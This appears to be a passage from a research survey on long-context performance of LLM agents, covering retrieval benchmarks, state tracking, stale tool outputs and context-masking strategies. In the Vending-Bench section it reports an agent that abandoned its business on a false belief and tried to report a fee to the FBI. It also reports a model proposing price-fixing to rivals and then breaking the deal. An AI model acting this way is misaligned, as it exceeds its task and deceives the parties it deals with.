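| Length of the conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000–512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to a million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

From one model to the next, the shortfall at the longest lengths dropped from 26.2 points to 3.7. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, only 14 months after *Context Rot*. For at least one frontier model, finding a specific earlier message in a long history is now close to solved, even when seven others look just like it. OpenAI gives no Claude or Gemini scores on this test, so its results don't show whether other frontier models do as well.

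### When there are many near misses

Document search is a less artificial version of the same task, and performance is still poor at a million tokens. Gollapudi and colleagues gave their MS MARCO test to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, without special training. Its first answer was right for 95.0% of the queries with 500 documents in the context, but for 16.2% with 10,000 documents.

The way the researchers built the collection suggests that the decline came from similar wrong documents rather than from length. For each of 400 queries, they included the right document and 24 near misses, which a search model had picked as the most similar wrong ones. This made 10,000 documents in total. The smaller collections kept all 400 right documents and added a random selection of the rest. In the 500-document version, only about one query in four had any of its own near misses in the context, while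 in the full version every query had all 24. Some near misses may have answered the query, in which case the test counted a good choice as wrong.

Gollapudi and colleagues also trained a standard vector retriever, a type of search software that turns the query and each document into a list of numbers and picks the closest match. It handles each document separately, so it never processes a long context. Its accuracy on MS MARCO still fell almost as far as Gemini's, from 95.5% to 20.2%, while on HotpotQA, another set of questions, it fell only from 99.0% to 79.5%. Most of Gemini's decline on MS MARCO therefore probably comes from the near misses rather than from the number of tokens.

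An agent's history often contains many passages that resemble the right one but are wrong. It may include six versions of the same file, a dozen test reports that differ in a few lines, and several searches with overlapping results. The number of plausible wrong answers grows with the history, and a needle test with unrelated filler doesn't measure this effect. MSA-4B, a research model built for very long contexts, had nearly perfect needle scores but chose the right MS MARCO document only 16.0% of the time at 10,000 documents.

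### Following links and tracking changes

Some questions about a long history can't be answered from a single passage. GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, fills the context with a list of links between randomly named points. In the easier task, the model must name every point with a link to a given one, which takes a complete scan but no reasoning from one link to the next. The harder task is a breadth-first search, where the model follows links outward from one point and returns all points a certain number of steps away. If it misses a link early on, it may also miss the points that link leads to.

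Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model in June of that year, gives results for both tasks. The scores account for both the correct points the model missed and the incorrect points it returned.

| Model | Direct links, 256,000 tokens | Direct links, 1 million | Breadth-first search, 256,000 | Breadth-first search, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
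| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

As the GraphWalks prompt grew, Mythos 5 lost 2.5 points on the direct links and 11.7 on the search, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost more on both. The earlier Claude Mythos Preview lost 11.4 points on the search, so although Mythos 5 scored higher at both lengths, it held up no better on that task. Chroma points out that a longer prompt also contains a larger graph, which makes the task harder. The scores therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of having more material to work through.

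An agent more often has to keep track of something that changes. After thirty edits to a file, its current content may not appear anywhere in the history, so the agent has to work it out from the original and all the edits, or open the file again. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) call this ability state tracking and test it with six tasks. In one, the model sees some source files and a series of real code changes, then has to write out a few lines as they stand at the end. In another, it tracks balls under cups as somebody swaps them around on 100 tables. The other four involve piles of coins, a stock market's list of open orders, a set of machine-learning experiments running in parallel, and a series of code changes with two in the wrong order.

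The researchers tested 30 models. Because the tests use different scales, they converted each score to standard deviations above or below the mean for all models and lengths before averaging. The bottom row shows simple guessing strategies, such as answering that nothing has changed.

| State tracking | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
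| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| Guessing | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The five commercial models had similar scores at 8,000 tokens, and their scores fell by 0.8 to 1.5 standard deviations by 128,000. Lookup declined much less over the same range. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, went from 100.0% to 99.1% on a set of needle tests, while its state-tracking score dropped from 0.31 to −0.46, below the level of guessing. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models were still almost perfect at lookup but often did no better than guessing on the tasks with cups, coins and orders.

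One reason seems to be that the models don't build up the current state as they read. In the market test, several open models were about equally accurate when the events came in reverse order, which would be surprising if they had tracked the events one by one. Reasoning models often tried to track the state in writing instead. One Qwen 3.5 model ran out of reasoning tokens at swap 817 in the cup game. Doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought no further improvement on average.

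These tests are harsher than most agent work, since Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve them with code. An agent could write a short script to follow the swaps, and could reopen a file at any time. Longer histories also contained more changes to apply, so length and difficulty rose together, as in GraphWalks. The commercial models were given only 50 questions per test, so small differences between those models mean little.

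The other half of LEAPS avoids part of this problem. In it, models must learn a pattern from examples, such as predicting a chess player's next move from earlier games. More context means more evidence about the same player, so accuracy should rise with length if reading more text doesn't hurt performance. For the commercial models, it mostly stayed flat or dipped. From 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 0.68 to 0.93, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 1.00 to 0.91 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 1.59 to 1.24. Either the extra games held little new information or the harm from the longer context cancelled out their benefit.

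### Longer without being harder

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) comes closest to varying length alone on a difficult task with recent models. It uses real citations between scientific papers published since April 2026, too late for the models to have learned them in training. The model has to decide whether a chain of citations connects two papers, pick which of several papers a chain leads to, or count all the papers reachable from a starting point. Filler pads the context to the chosen length. In most cases it is unrelated text such as program code, essays or Wikipedia articles, so a longer context doesn't require a longer search.

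GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens, with no clear trend. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71%, 64% and 60%. Neither change was statistically significant.

This is evidence against the idea that every added token does harm, but it is weaker than it looks. No setting had more than 100 questions, so an 11-point difference is compatible with anything from no decline to a decline of more than 20 points. GPT-5.6 Luna also had little room to get worse, since it answered none of the counting questions correctly at any chain length and mostly answered "no" to the yes-or-no questions.

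Chain length had a much clearer effect. With the context held at 200,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83–87% on chains of up to 16 papers and 59% on chains of 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% on chains of 8 papers to 54% on chains of 32.

Together with the MRCR scores, this suggests that for strong models in late 2026, what the context contains matters more than how long it is. Unrelated text has little effect on their performance. They still do worse when a longer context adds more plausible wrong answers, more links to follow or more changes to apply, and an agent's history usually adds all three. A harness that removes old directory listings may save money without improving the agent's answers much. Removing five outdated copies of a file could help more, as long as the current one stays.

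### What the failures look like

For an agent, it also matters whether a failure is visible. In Chroma's tests, the Claude models often declined to answer when the context was long and ambiguous, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4, asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, replied that the chat history didn't contain the dates, although it did. An agent that makes this mistake, the "context miss" described earlier, can at least look again.

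*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using an invented encyclopedia of 8,780 entries that all looked alike. Recall stayed nearly perfect up to between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. How far it fell depended on whether the same facts were presented as prose, plain lines, a bulleted list or a table. For one model at 128,000 tokens, the best and worst formats were 48 points apart. When asked about facts that weren't in the text, no model made one up in any of 5,760 attempts. Instead, refusals to answer rose from zero to between 79% and 90% as the context approached a model's limit.

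The errors in GraphNIAH are harder to notice. Tran and Saparov added the option "none of these" to their multiple-choice questions, although it was never correct. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it 85 times out of 100, and its accuracy dropped from 68% to 14%. It also wrote only about half as much before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. Tran and Saparov conclude that the weaker models stop searching early once a negative answer is available. A coding agent could make the same mistake when asked whether any other part of a program still uses an old function. If it stops too soon and answers "no", the user can't tell that answer from the result of a complete search.

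## When an agent's own past misleads it

Unlike an ordinary document, an agent's history changes as the agent works, and the agent wrote much of it. Some of that history is wrong or out of date. The old port number in the earlier example was correct when the tool returned it but is now stale. If the agent has run the test command with the wrong option four times, its context contains four examples of the wrong option, and a model that is good at continuing patterns may produce a fifth. If the agent decided at step 6, before reading any logs, that the network was to blame, it may interpret later evidence to fit that conclusion. Keeping the full history preserves all of this material, which can mislead even a model that can find any line in it.

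### Fifty hotel bills

*Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, is the most direct test of stale information. In it, GPT-5 entered 50 hotel receipts in Dynamics 365, a live accounting system. The agent had to create a line for each charge, pick one of 23 expense categories, and continue until the amount left to allocate was exactly zero. Any remainder counted as a failure because it prevents the company from finalising the expense report.

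One hotel receipt from Syracuse totals $333.05: a room at $138.10, two hotel taxes of $6.82 and $10.23, "Entertainment External" at $101.58, and room service at $76.32. After the agent enters the room, the balance is $194.95, and after the first tax it is $188.13. An agent that mistakes the second tax for a duplicate and skips it finishes with $10.23 unallocated. "Entertainment External" belongs under "Business entertainment", a name that doesn't appear on the receipt. Each line takes two or three tool calls, and a single response can contain 500 to 3,000 tokens describing the form. By the last line, the history contains several versions of the form with different balances, and only the newest version shows the current one.

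Lodha and colleagues compared the full history with a context that kept only the last five tool calls and their results. A third version added a model-written summary of the three interactions just before those five. GPT-4.1 played the user in all three, because GPT-5 tended to stop and ask for confirmation and completed only 8.0% of the tasks when nobody was there to answer. They ran each version five times on the 50 receipts.

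| | Full history | Last five calls | Last five calls and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 71.0% | 79.0% | 91.6% |
| Tokens | 1.48 million | 0.54 million | 0.55 million |
| Hours for 50 tasks | 14.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Failures in 250 attempts | 73 | 53 | 21 |
| – acted on an outdated form | 34 | 6 | 4 |
| – stopped too early | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| – duplicated or skipped a repeated charge | 12 | 11 | 5 |
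| – chose the wrong category | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| – tool or navigation error | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| – amounts didn't add up | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With the full history, almost half of the failures came from acting on an old version of the form. In one example, the agent had entered a $180 room and a $40 tax, and the form showed both. Several calls later it went back to an earlier version, entered the room again and overshot the total by $180. Deleting old calls removed most of these errors but doubled the number of times the agent stopped early. In one such case, the line with the remaining balance of $240 had dropped out of the context. The agent added $45 for parking and submitted the form with $195 missing.

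The improvement from 71.0% to 79.0% is less certain than the improvement from adding the summary. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two versions overlap slightly, and results with five calls varied most from run to run. However, the three versions ranked in the same order on 30 travel receipts (76.0%, 86.6% and 95.0%) and on 32 receipts for meals and gifts (75.6%, 89.4% and 96.1%).

The paper presents its token counts as totals for all 50 tasks, but they are more likely averages per task. If they were totals, the corresponding output of about 2,500 tokens would be only 50 per task, far too few for that many tool calls. The paper also treats the reduction in tokens as a direct cost saving, which ignores the caching discount.

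Performance wasn't very sensitive to the number of calls kept. Keeping three calls gave 74.0%, five gave 79.0% and ten gave 80.0%, all higher than keeping the full history. With five calls kept, summarising one earlier interaction gave 86.4%, summarising three gave 91.6%, and summarising five or all of them gave 92.0%.

The summary helped much more than a longer window, which is odd because a window of ten calls already contains, word for word, the three interactions that the summary covers. Earlier summaries may have stayed in the context and added up to a list of finished items, but the published algorithm does not make clear whether they did. Or the model may have used a short list of its actions better than the forms themselves. The example summary in the paper reads like a checklist, with entries such as a hotel tax line of $14.40.

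Claude Sonnet 4.5's results followed the same order, with smaller differences. It needed no simulated user and completed 88.0% of the hotel receipts with the full history, 92.0% with only five calls kept, and 94.5% with the summary added. The gain from 88.0% to 92.0% is two receipts out of 50. Deleting old calls cut the tokens from 3.56 million to 2.16 million, but the running time rose from 6.2 hours to 10.7. The paper doesn't explain the slowdown. Lost caching may be partly responsible, though GPT-5 ran much faster with the same deletions.

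### Why this task favours forgetting

The accounting form keeps the result of everything the agent has done, including the lines, the total and the balance. The receipt stays in the prompt. The best next action therefore depends on the task and the latest observation oₜ, and hardly at all on the rest of the history hₜ. An old version of the form adds almost nothing to the current one and may contradict it. If the agent forgets something, it can look at the form again with one tool call. The early stops happened because the agent didn't make that call.

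In debugging, by contrast, the current files don't show which repairs the agent has already tried and undone, or why it rejected an approach. If those steps drop out of the context, the agent may repeat them. Lodha and colleagues limit their claim to structured tasks within one session, with verbose tool responses and a strict test of completion. For such tasks, their result supports deleting old observations whenever the environment keeps an up-to-date record.

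### Copying earlier mistakes

If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. The length at which half of its runs are still free of errors is

ln 0.5 / ln p,

which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and only 34 for p = 0.98. The formula assumes that p stays constant. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that it falls as a task goes on, partly because the model sees its own errors.

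Researchers gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

To separate the effect of errors from that of length, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect, so length alone did little to reduce accuracy. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from models' ability to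 learn a task from examples in the prompt, since a history of wrong sums is also a set of examples.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving the task instead of continuing the text plausibly. Another is that the context no longer contained the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

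Asking a model to check its previous answers was less effective. It helped Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the checks used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, because they often failed at the check, sometimes through arithmetic mistakes. Keeping only the latest turns helped Gemma3-12B, and shorter windows helped more. But this task, like the expense form, suits forgetting, because the model needs only the latest total from its history.

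The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read existing notes on failed agent runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning was involved in 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) and 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping). They didn't test whether the agents would succeed with the earlier mistakes removed, so their estimates don't show whether an agent that repeats a failed search is copying its earlier behavior or is unable to come up with a better search.

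Frontier agents in 2026 usually reason before they act, so copying their own earlier errors is probably a smaller problem for them than for these models. But the evidence that reasoning stops this copying still comes from one model family doing arithmetic.

### Answering before the facts are in

Suppose a child makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and we want to know how long it takes to have 60. Eight melt per hour, so the child gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split problems like this into fragments and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. If the fragment about melting comes last, the model can divide 60 by 20 and answer 3 hours before seeing it, and that wrong answer is then in its history when the fragment arrives.

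Researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and maths, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, models scored 39% lower when they received a problem in fragments over several messages than when they received it all at once. Putting the same fragments into a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the new wording explains little of the loss. Most of the loss came from inconsistency: the models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same problem more than doubled.

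Laban and Hayashi attribute this partly to the models answering too early and then relying too heavily on those answers. They also tried ending the conversation with a message that restated every fragment. The table compares the results on four of the tasks.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All fragments in one message, no earlier conversation | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One fragment per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
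| One fragment per turn, then all of them restated | 66.5% | 76.6% |

In the first and last rows, the final message contains everything the model needs. The last row adds only the earlier conversation, which consists of the same facts in pieces and the model's replies to them. That history lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 18. Here it would be better to throw away the conversation and start again from the list of requirements.

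Reasoning didn't help much in this test. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its one-message performance and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%, about the same as GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. Their replies were also a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model can later confuse with the user's requirements. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result on running totals. A model can recompute a sum from the dictionary and ignore the old answer, but an assumption in the middle of a draft program is harder to distinguish from a user's requirement.

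The problem persists in models newer than those in that test. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (May 2026) wrote that even frontier models still do worse over several turns. They trained smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to respond to a fragmented request as they would to a complete one, and recovered 92% to 100% of the single-message performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also argue that the models have the necessary ability, and attribute the loss to a gap between what users intend and what models understand. Both papers suggest that the loss comes from a behavior that developers can correct. It is unclear how large the loss is in the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

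A coding agent also receives its problem in pieces, as it opens one file after another. It has an advantage over the models in these conversations because a failing test can directly show that an assumption is wrong.

### Returning to an earlier task

Some agents keep a history across several tasks for the same person. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an agent could resume an earlier task. They split each of 56 web tasks into two parts. For example, the agent might first look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants "near that airport". Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks, with the thoughts, actions and comments from each step, until the context reached between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens.

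The agents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time with nothing inserted. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%. The paper's abstract describes a general fall to below 10%, but the rate for o4-mini, the only reasoning model tested, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%.

Depending on the model, the agent failed to return to the right website in 40% to 72% of runs. In many of these, it continued the most recent inserted task. For example, when asked for the map of a Six Flags park in Mexico, it might keep looking for restaurants on Yelp. The new instruction was in the context, so this looks more like continuing a pattern than losing a fact. Over 40% of the runs with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini ended in a loop of repeated actions, although the prompt included instructions for getting out of one. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of agent failures, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) attribute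 the decline to lost objectives and loops rather than to failed retrieval. Chung and colleagues' counts don't support that contrast, because for every model, about half or more of the failed runs never got back to the right site.

They also had the model summarise the relevant history before each action. This brought modest gains at 150,000 tokens for three of the four models. In a few cases, the agent carried on with the wrong task even though the summary was correct.

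The comparison with the baseline exaggerates the effect of length. In the baseline, which had no inserted tasks, the agent could continue from where it had stopped. In every other condition, the researchers moved it to the website of the last inserted task, so it also had to find its way back, however short the interruption. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer models. Judging by their lookup scores, these models would probably find the airport in the history, but the scores are not evidence that they would stop following the latest task.

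### Breakdowns without a full context

Backlund and Petersson (2025) found in *Vending-Bench* that agents' breakdowns did not coincide with the context filling up, which suggests that long contexts are not the main cause. Models ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee from a starting balance of $500. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically consumed about 25 million tokens. The harness sent only the latest 30,000 tokens of history at each call, and the agent could keep notes outside the context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 compared with $844 for the one human who tried, but every model had runs that broke down.

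On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales on day 102, which was 51 days after its context had reached the limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped on day 8, 24 days before reaching it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the context filled was only 0.167, though it would be 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that a full context causes breakdowns, because a model that uses more messages per simulated day both fills its context and reaches the end of the run on an earlier day. The long gaps for individual models are better evidence on that question. Backlund and Petersson also varied the limit for GPT-4o mini and found that agents with more history did worse, though they had only five highly variable runs per setting.

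The breakdowns usually began with a false belief. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived. They came later in the day, so its attempt to restock the machine failed. Waiting would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead concluded that the system had failed, declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. It then kept answering for hundreds of messages that the business no longer existed.

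A sliding window can't fix this kind of failure, because the agent restates its original mistake in every reply, which keeps the mistake in context even after the first instance drops out. In one run that recovered, Gemini 2.0 Flash reread an email and noticed from its date that the products had arrived after its attempt to restock.

Newer models have largely stopped failing this way. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a harder successor with hostile suppliers and delayed deliveries, where each run covers a simulated year and many millions of tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017 on this test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* reports a comment from Andon Labs, the company behind the test, that the best models no longer struggle with long-term coherence and that negotiation and pricing had made the difference. Vending Times' *AI models collude,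 break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The misconduct in that contest was commercial, with GPT-5.6 Sol proposing a minimum price to its rivals and soon selling below it. A Vending-Bench 2 run is longer than any current context window, so the agents that now stay coherent for a simulated year do so without seeing most of their history.

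## Deleting old turns and masking tool outputs

The methods that use the least compute shorten a history without calling a model. The harness deletes or masks old text by a fixed rule, whether or not it still matters. Truncation deletes the oldest turns until the context fits under a token limit. A last-N window keeps the latest N pairs of action and result, however long they are. Observation masking keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but replaces all but the latest M tool outputs with short placeholders.

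### Ten steps under three rules

At step t, masking builds the context like this:

```
context = instructions + task
for i = 1 to t − 1:
    add reasoning[i] and action[i]
    if i ≥ t − M:  add output[i]
    else:          add "[old output removed]"
```

Suppose a coding agent has taken ten steps to repair some failing tests. The table shows what remains of those steps at step 11 if the harness keeps at most 2,400 tokens of history, the last three pairs, or the last three outputs.

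| Step | Action | Output | Tokens | Truncation | Last three pairs | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | 40 names | 300 | gone | gone | action only |
| 2 | Run the tests | Login test can't connect | 900 | gone | gone | action only |
| 3 | Open db.py | Code using port 5432 | 2,000 | gone | gone | action only |
| 4 | Open the configuration | Port is 5433 | 200 | gone | gone | action only |
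| 5 | Search for "5432" | Found in db.py and backup.py | 100 | kept | gone | action only |
| 6 | Change 5432 to 5433 in db.py | Saved | 100 | kept | gone | action only |
| 7 | Run the tests | Report test fails | 900 | kept | gone | action only |
| 8 | Open report.py | Code | 700 | kept | kept | kept |
| 9 | Correct a date format | Saved | 100 | kept | kept | kept |
| 10 | Run the tests | All pass | 400 | kept | kept | kept |
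| | | Total | 5,700 | 2,300 | 1,200 | about 1,550 |

The old port number is still in backup.py, which no test covers. After truncation, the model sees both the search result and the correct number, though a 2,200-token limit would have removed the search result. If it keeps only the last three pairs, it sees a corrected date and a clean test run, so it will probably stop there. With masking, it sees that it searched for 5432 and changed db.py to 5433, but not that the search also found backup.py, unless it mentioned this in its reasoning. It can, however, repeat the search.

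Masking works because tool outputs make up most of an agent's history. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, put their share at about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open coding agent. If the same share applied to the 100-call example, keeping the latest ten outputs would reduce the final context from 203,000 tokens to about 55,000, compared with 25,000 for the ten-step window. A masked history also keeps growing, because the actions and reasoning stay in it. *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, a 2026 paper on agent memory, therefore masks outputs first and deletes whole turns only if the prompt still doesn't fit.

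### What has to stay

A harness can't cut the history at any point it likes. Each tool call has an identifier, and its result carries the same one. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* page requires results to come immediately after their calls. If truncation removes a call but leaves its result, or the reverse, the request fails. LangChain, a library for building agents, documents the same error. When the model makes several calls at once, the harness has to keep or delete the whole group. Masking avoids the problem because it leaves the result in place and changes only its content.

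Harnesses normally keep the system instructions, the task and the latest few turns. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues also left error messages unmasked so that the agent could learn from malformed calls. When they masked these too, the failure rate for opening pages rose from 18.6% to 22.6% for one small model and from 20.4% to 24.6% for another.

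According to Anthropic's *Context editing* page, when a customer's own program edits earlier turns, it can invalidate the reasoning blocks in every later turn on recent Claude models. Edits made by Anthropic's server don't have this effect.

The timing of the cuts largely determines the bill. Masking one more output at every step changes the text ten steps back, so the server has to process the latest ten steps again each time. In the 100-call example at GPT-6 Astra's prices, that would cost about $20, compared with $12.73 for the full history. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* instead waits until the next call would exceed a limit, then masks the oldest outputs until the context is below half of it. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, this would happen only twice in the 100 calls, and the bill would be about $9.60. (Both figures assume that outputs make up 84% of each step and that a placeholder takes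 15 tokens.)

### The Complexity Trap

Lindenbauer and colleagues tested whether having a model summarise old turns is worth the extra trouble compared with masking old tool outputs. They ran SWE-agent on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 250 turns per problem. One version masked all but the latest ten outputs, and another had a model summarise 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten turns unchanged. Both always kept the system instructions and the task prompt in context, so the study doesn't show what happens when a harness deletes the task.

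| Problems solved, cost per problem | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

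Masking cut the cost by more than half in four of the five setups. Summaries had no consistent advantage over masking. Their solve rate was up to 1 point higher in three setups, and 1 and 5 points lower in the other two. The paper concludes that neither method significantly reduces the solve rate compared with full history. However, in its results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, masking lowered the rate by 4 points and summaries by 9, and both drops were statistically significant.

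Masking may not save money under every pricing scheme. In the runs by Yang and colleagues described earlier, the same ten-output masking raised the cost when there was a large caching discount.

The right window size also depends on the harness. On OpenHands, another coding agent, masking with a window of ten outputs worked much worse than summaries and matched them only with a window of 58. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, which use up places in the window, whereas SWE-agent removes some of them.

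They also tried a hybrid, which masks from the start and summarises only after 43 turns have accumulated. It cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. This test used one model and 50 problems, so the reported 2.6-point gain in solve rate amounts to about one problem. When they left the summary interval at 21 turns, the hybrid lost its cost advantage, partly because the two methods kept invalidating the cache.

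### Where the benefit comes from

Much of the benefit of masking comes from letting the agent finish. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested four open models with context windows of different sizes. Without context management, a run failed when it outgrew the window. On SWE-bench Verified, masking raised the average success rate by about 35 points with a window of 32,000 tokens, but by less than 3 points with 128,000. Over the same range, the share of unmanaged runs that overflowed fell from 78.7% to 8.7%. An agent with a million-token window will rarely overflow on tasks of this length, so masking would probably do little to improve its accuracy.

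Search agents can gain more, because their outputs contain many irrelevant pages. Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept only the results of the latest five turns in context and stored every page so that the agent could reopen it. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, masking raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from 62.9% to 74.6%. GPT-OSS-120B's score only rose from 79.4% to 79.5%, and on GAIA it fell from 72.8% to 68.0%.

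The tiny change on BrowseComp-Plus is the net result of larger effects in both directions. For GPT-OSS-120B, masking made about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, while for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B it corrected three answers for each one it made wrong. Masking also added 53.5 tool calls per question for Qwen and 68.7 for GPT-OSS. Zhang and colleagues conclude that masking helps most when the search engine finds good evidence but the model can't yet separate it from the noise. The pattern is rough, though, and they tested no closed frontier models.

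### Conversations that go back

Deletion does much more harm in *Context-Agent* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which studies conversations that leave a subject and return to it. The researchers built 405 conversations of about 10 to 25 turns on everyday planning and programming. The user changes the subject and revises earlier instructions, and at the end the model has to complete a task that draws on the whole conversation. The score is the share of yes-or-no checks that the result passes.

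GPT-4.1 scored 86.0% with the full history and 55.2% with only the last four turns. Three other models lost between 21 and 26 points. Deleting so much was unnecessary, since even the 25-turn conversations averaged only about 12,800 tokens with GPT-4.1. Keeping only four turns is severe truncation, and keeping more would presumably have lowered the scores less.

The researchers' own method stores the conversation as a set of trees, one per topic. A small model classifies each new message as continuing the current branch, starting a new one or returning to an old one. The main model then receives the current branch word for word and short summaries of everything else. GPT-4.1 scored 88.9% with this method, using about half the tokens of the full history.

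Choosing old turns only for their similarity to the new message worked badly. For DeepSeek-V3, retrieving three or five similar turns from a linear history gave 41.5%, slightly less than the 42.8% from keeping the last four turns. The full history gave 64.3% and the tree 69.3%. A similar turn may contain the right words but not the decisions that led to it or later changed it.

Hu and colleagues designed these conversations to suit their method, and they switched off the models' reasoning. But truncation also did badly on TopiOCQA, an existing set of conversations that change topic. There, Llama 3.1-70B gave exactly the right answer 13.3% of the time with the full history, 7.1% with truncation and 16.2% with the tree.

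### When deleting is safe

Three factors explain most of the difference between the coding runs and these conversations: whether the agent can reread the item, whether the task returns to old matters, and whether the deleted text exists elsewhere.

A coding agent can usually reopen a file or rerun a test. Each SWE-bench problem concerns one bug, so the agent seldom has to resume something it left long ago. Its edits are on disk, and masking also leaves its conclusions in the reasoning. The hotel bills that Lodha and colleagues tested depend even less on old turns because the form always shows the current state, and keeping only the last five calls helped there. But suppose a user in a planning conversation says at turn 3 that one guest can't eat nuts, then asks for a menu at turn 20. A model that sees only the last four turns has lost that information and has no file to reopen. It could ask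 again, but only if it realised something was missing.

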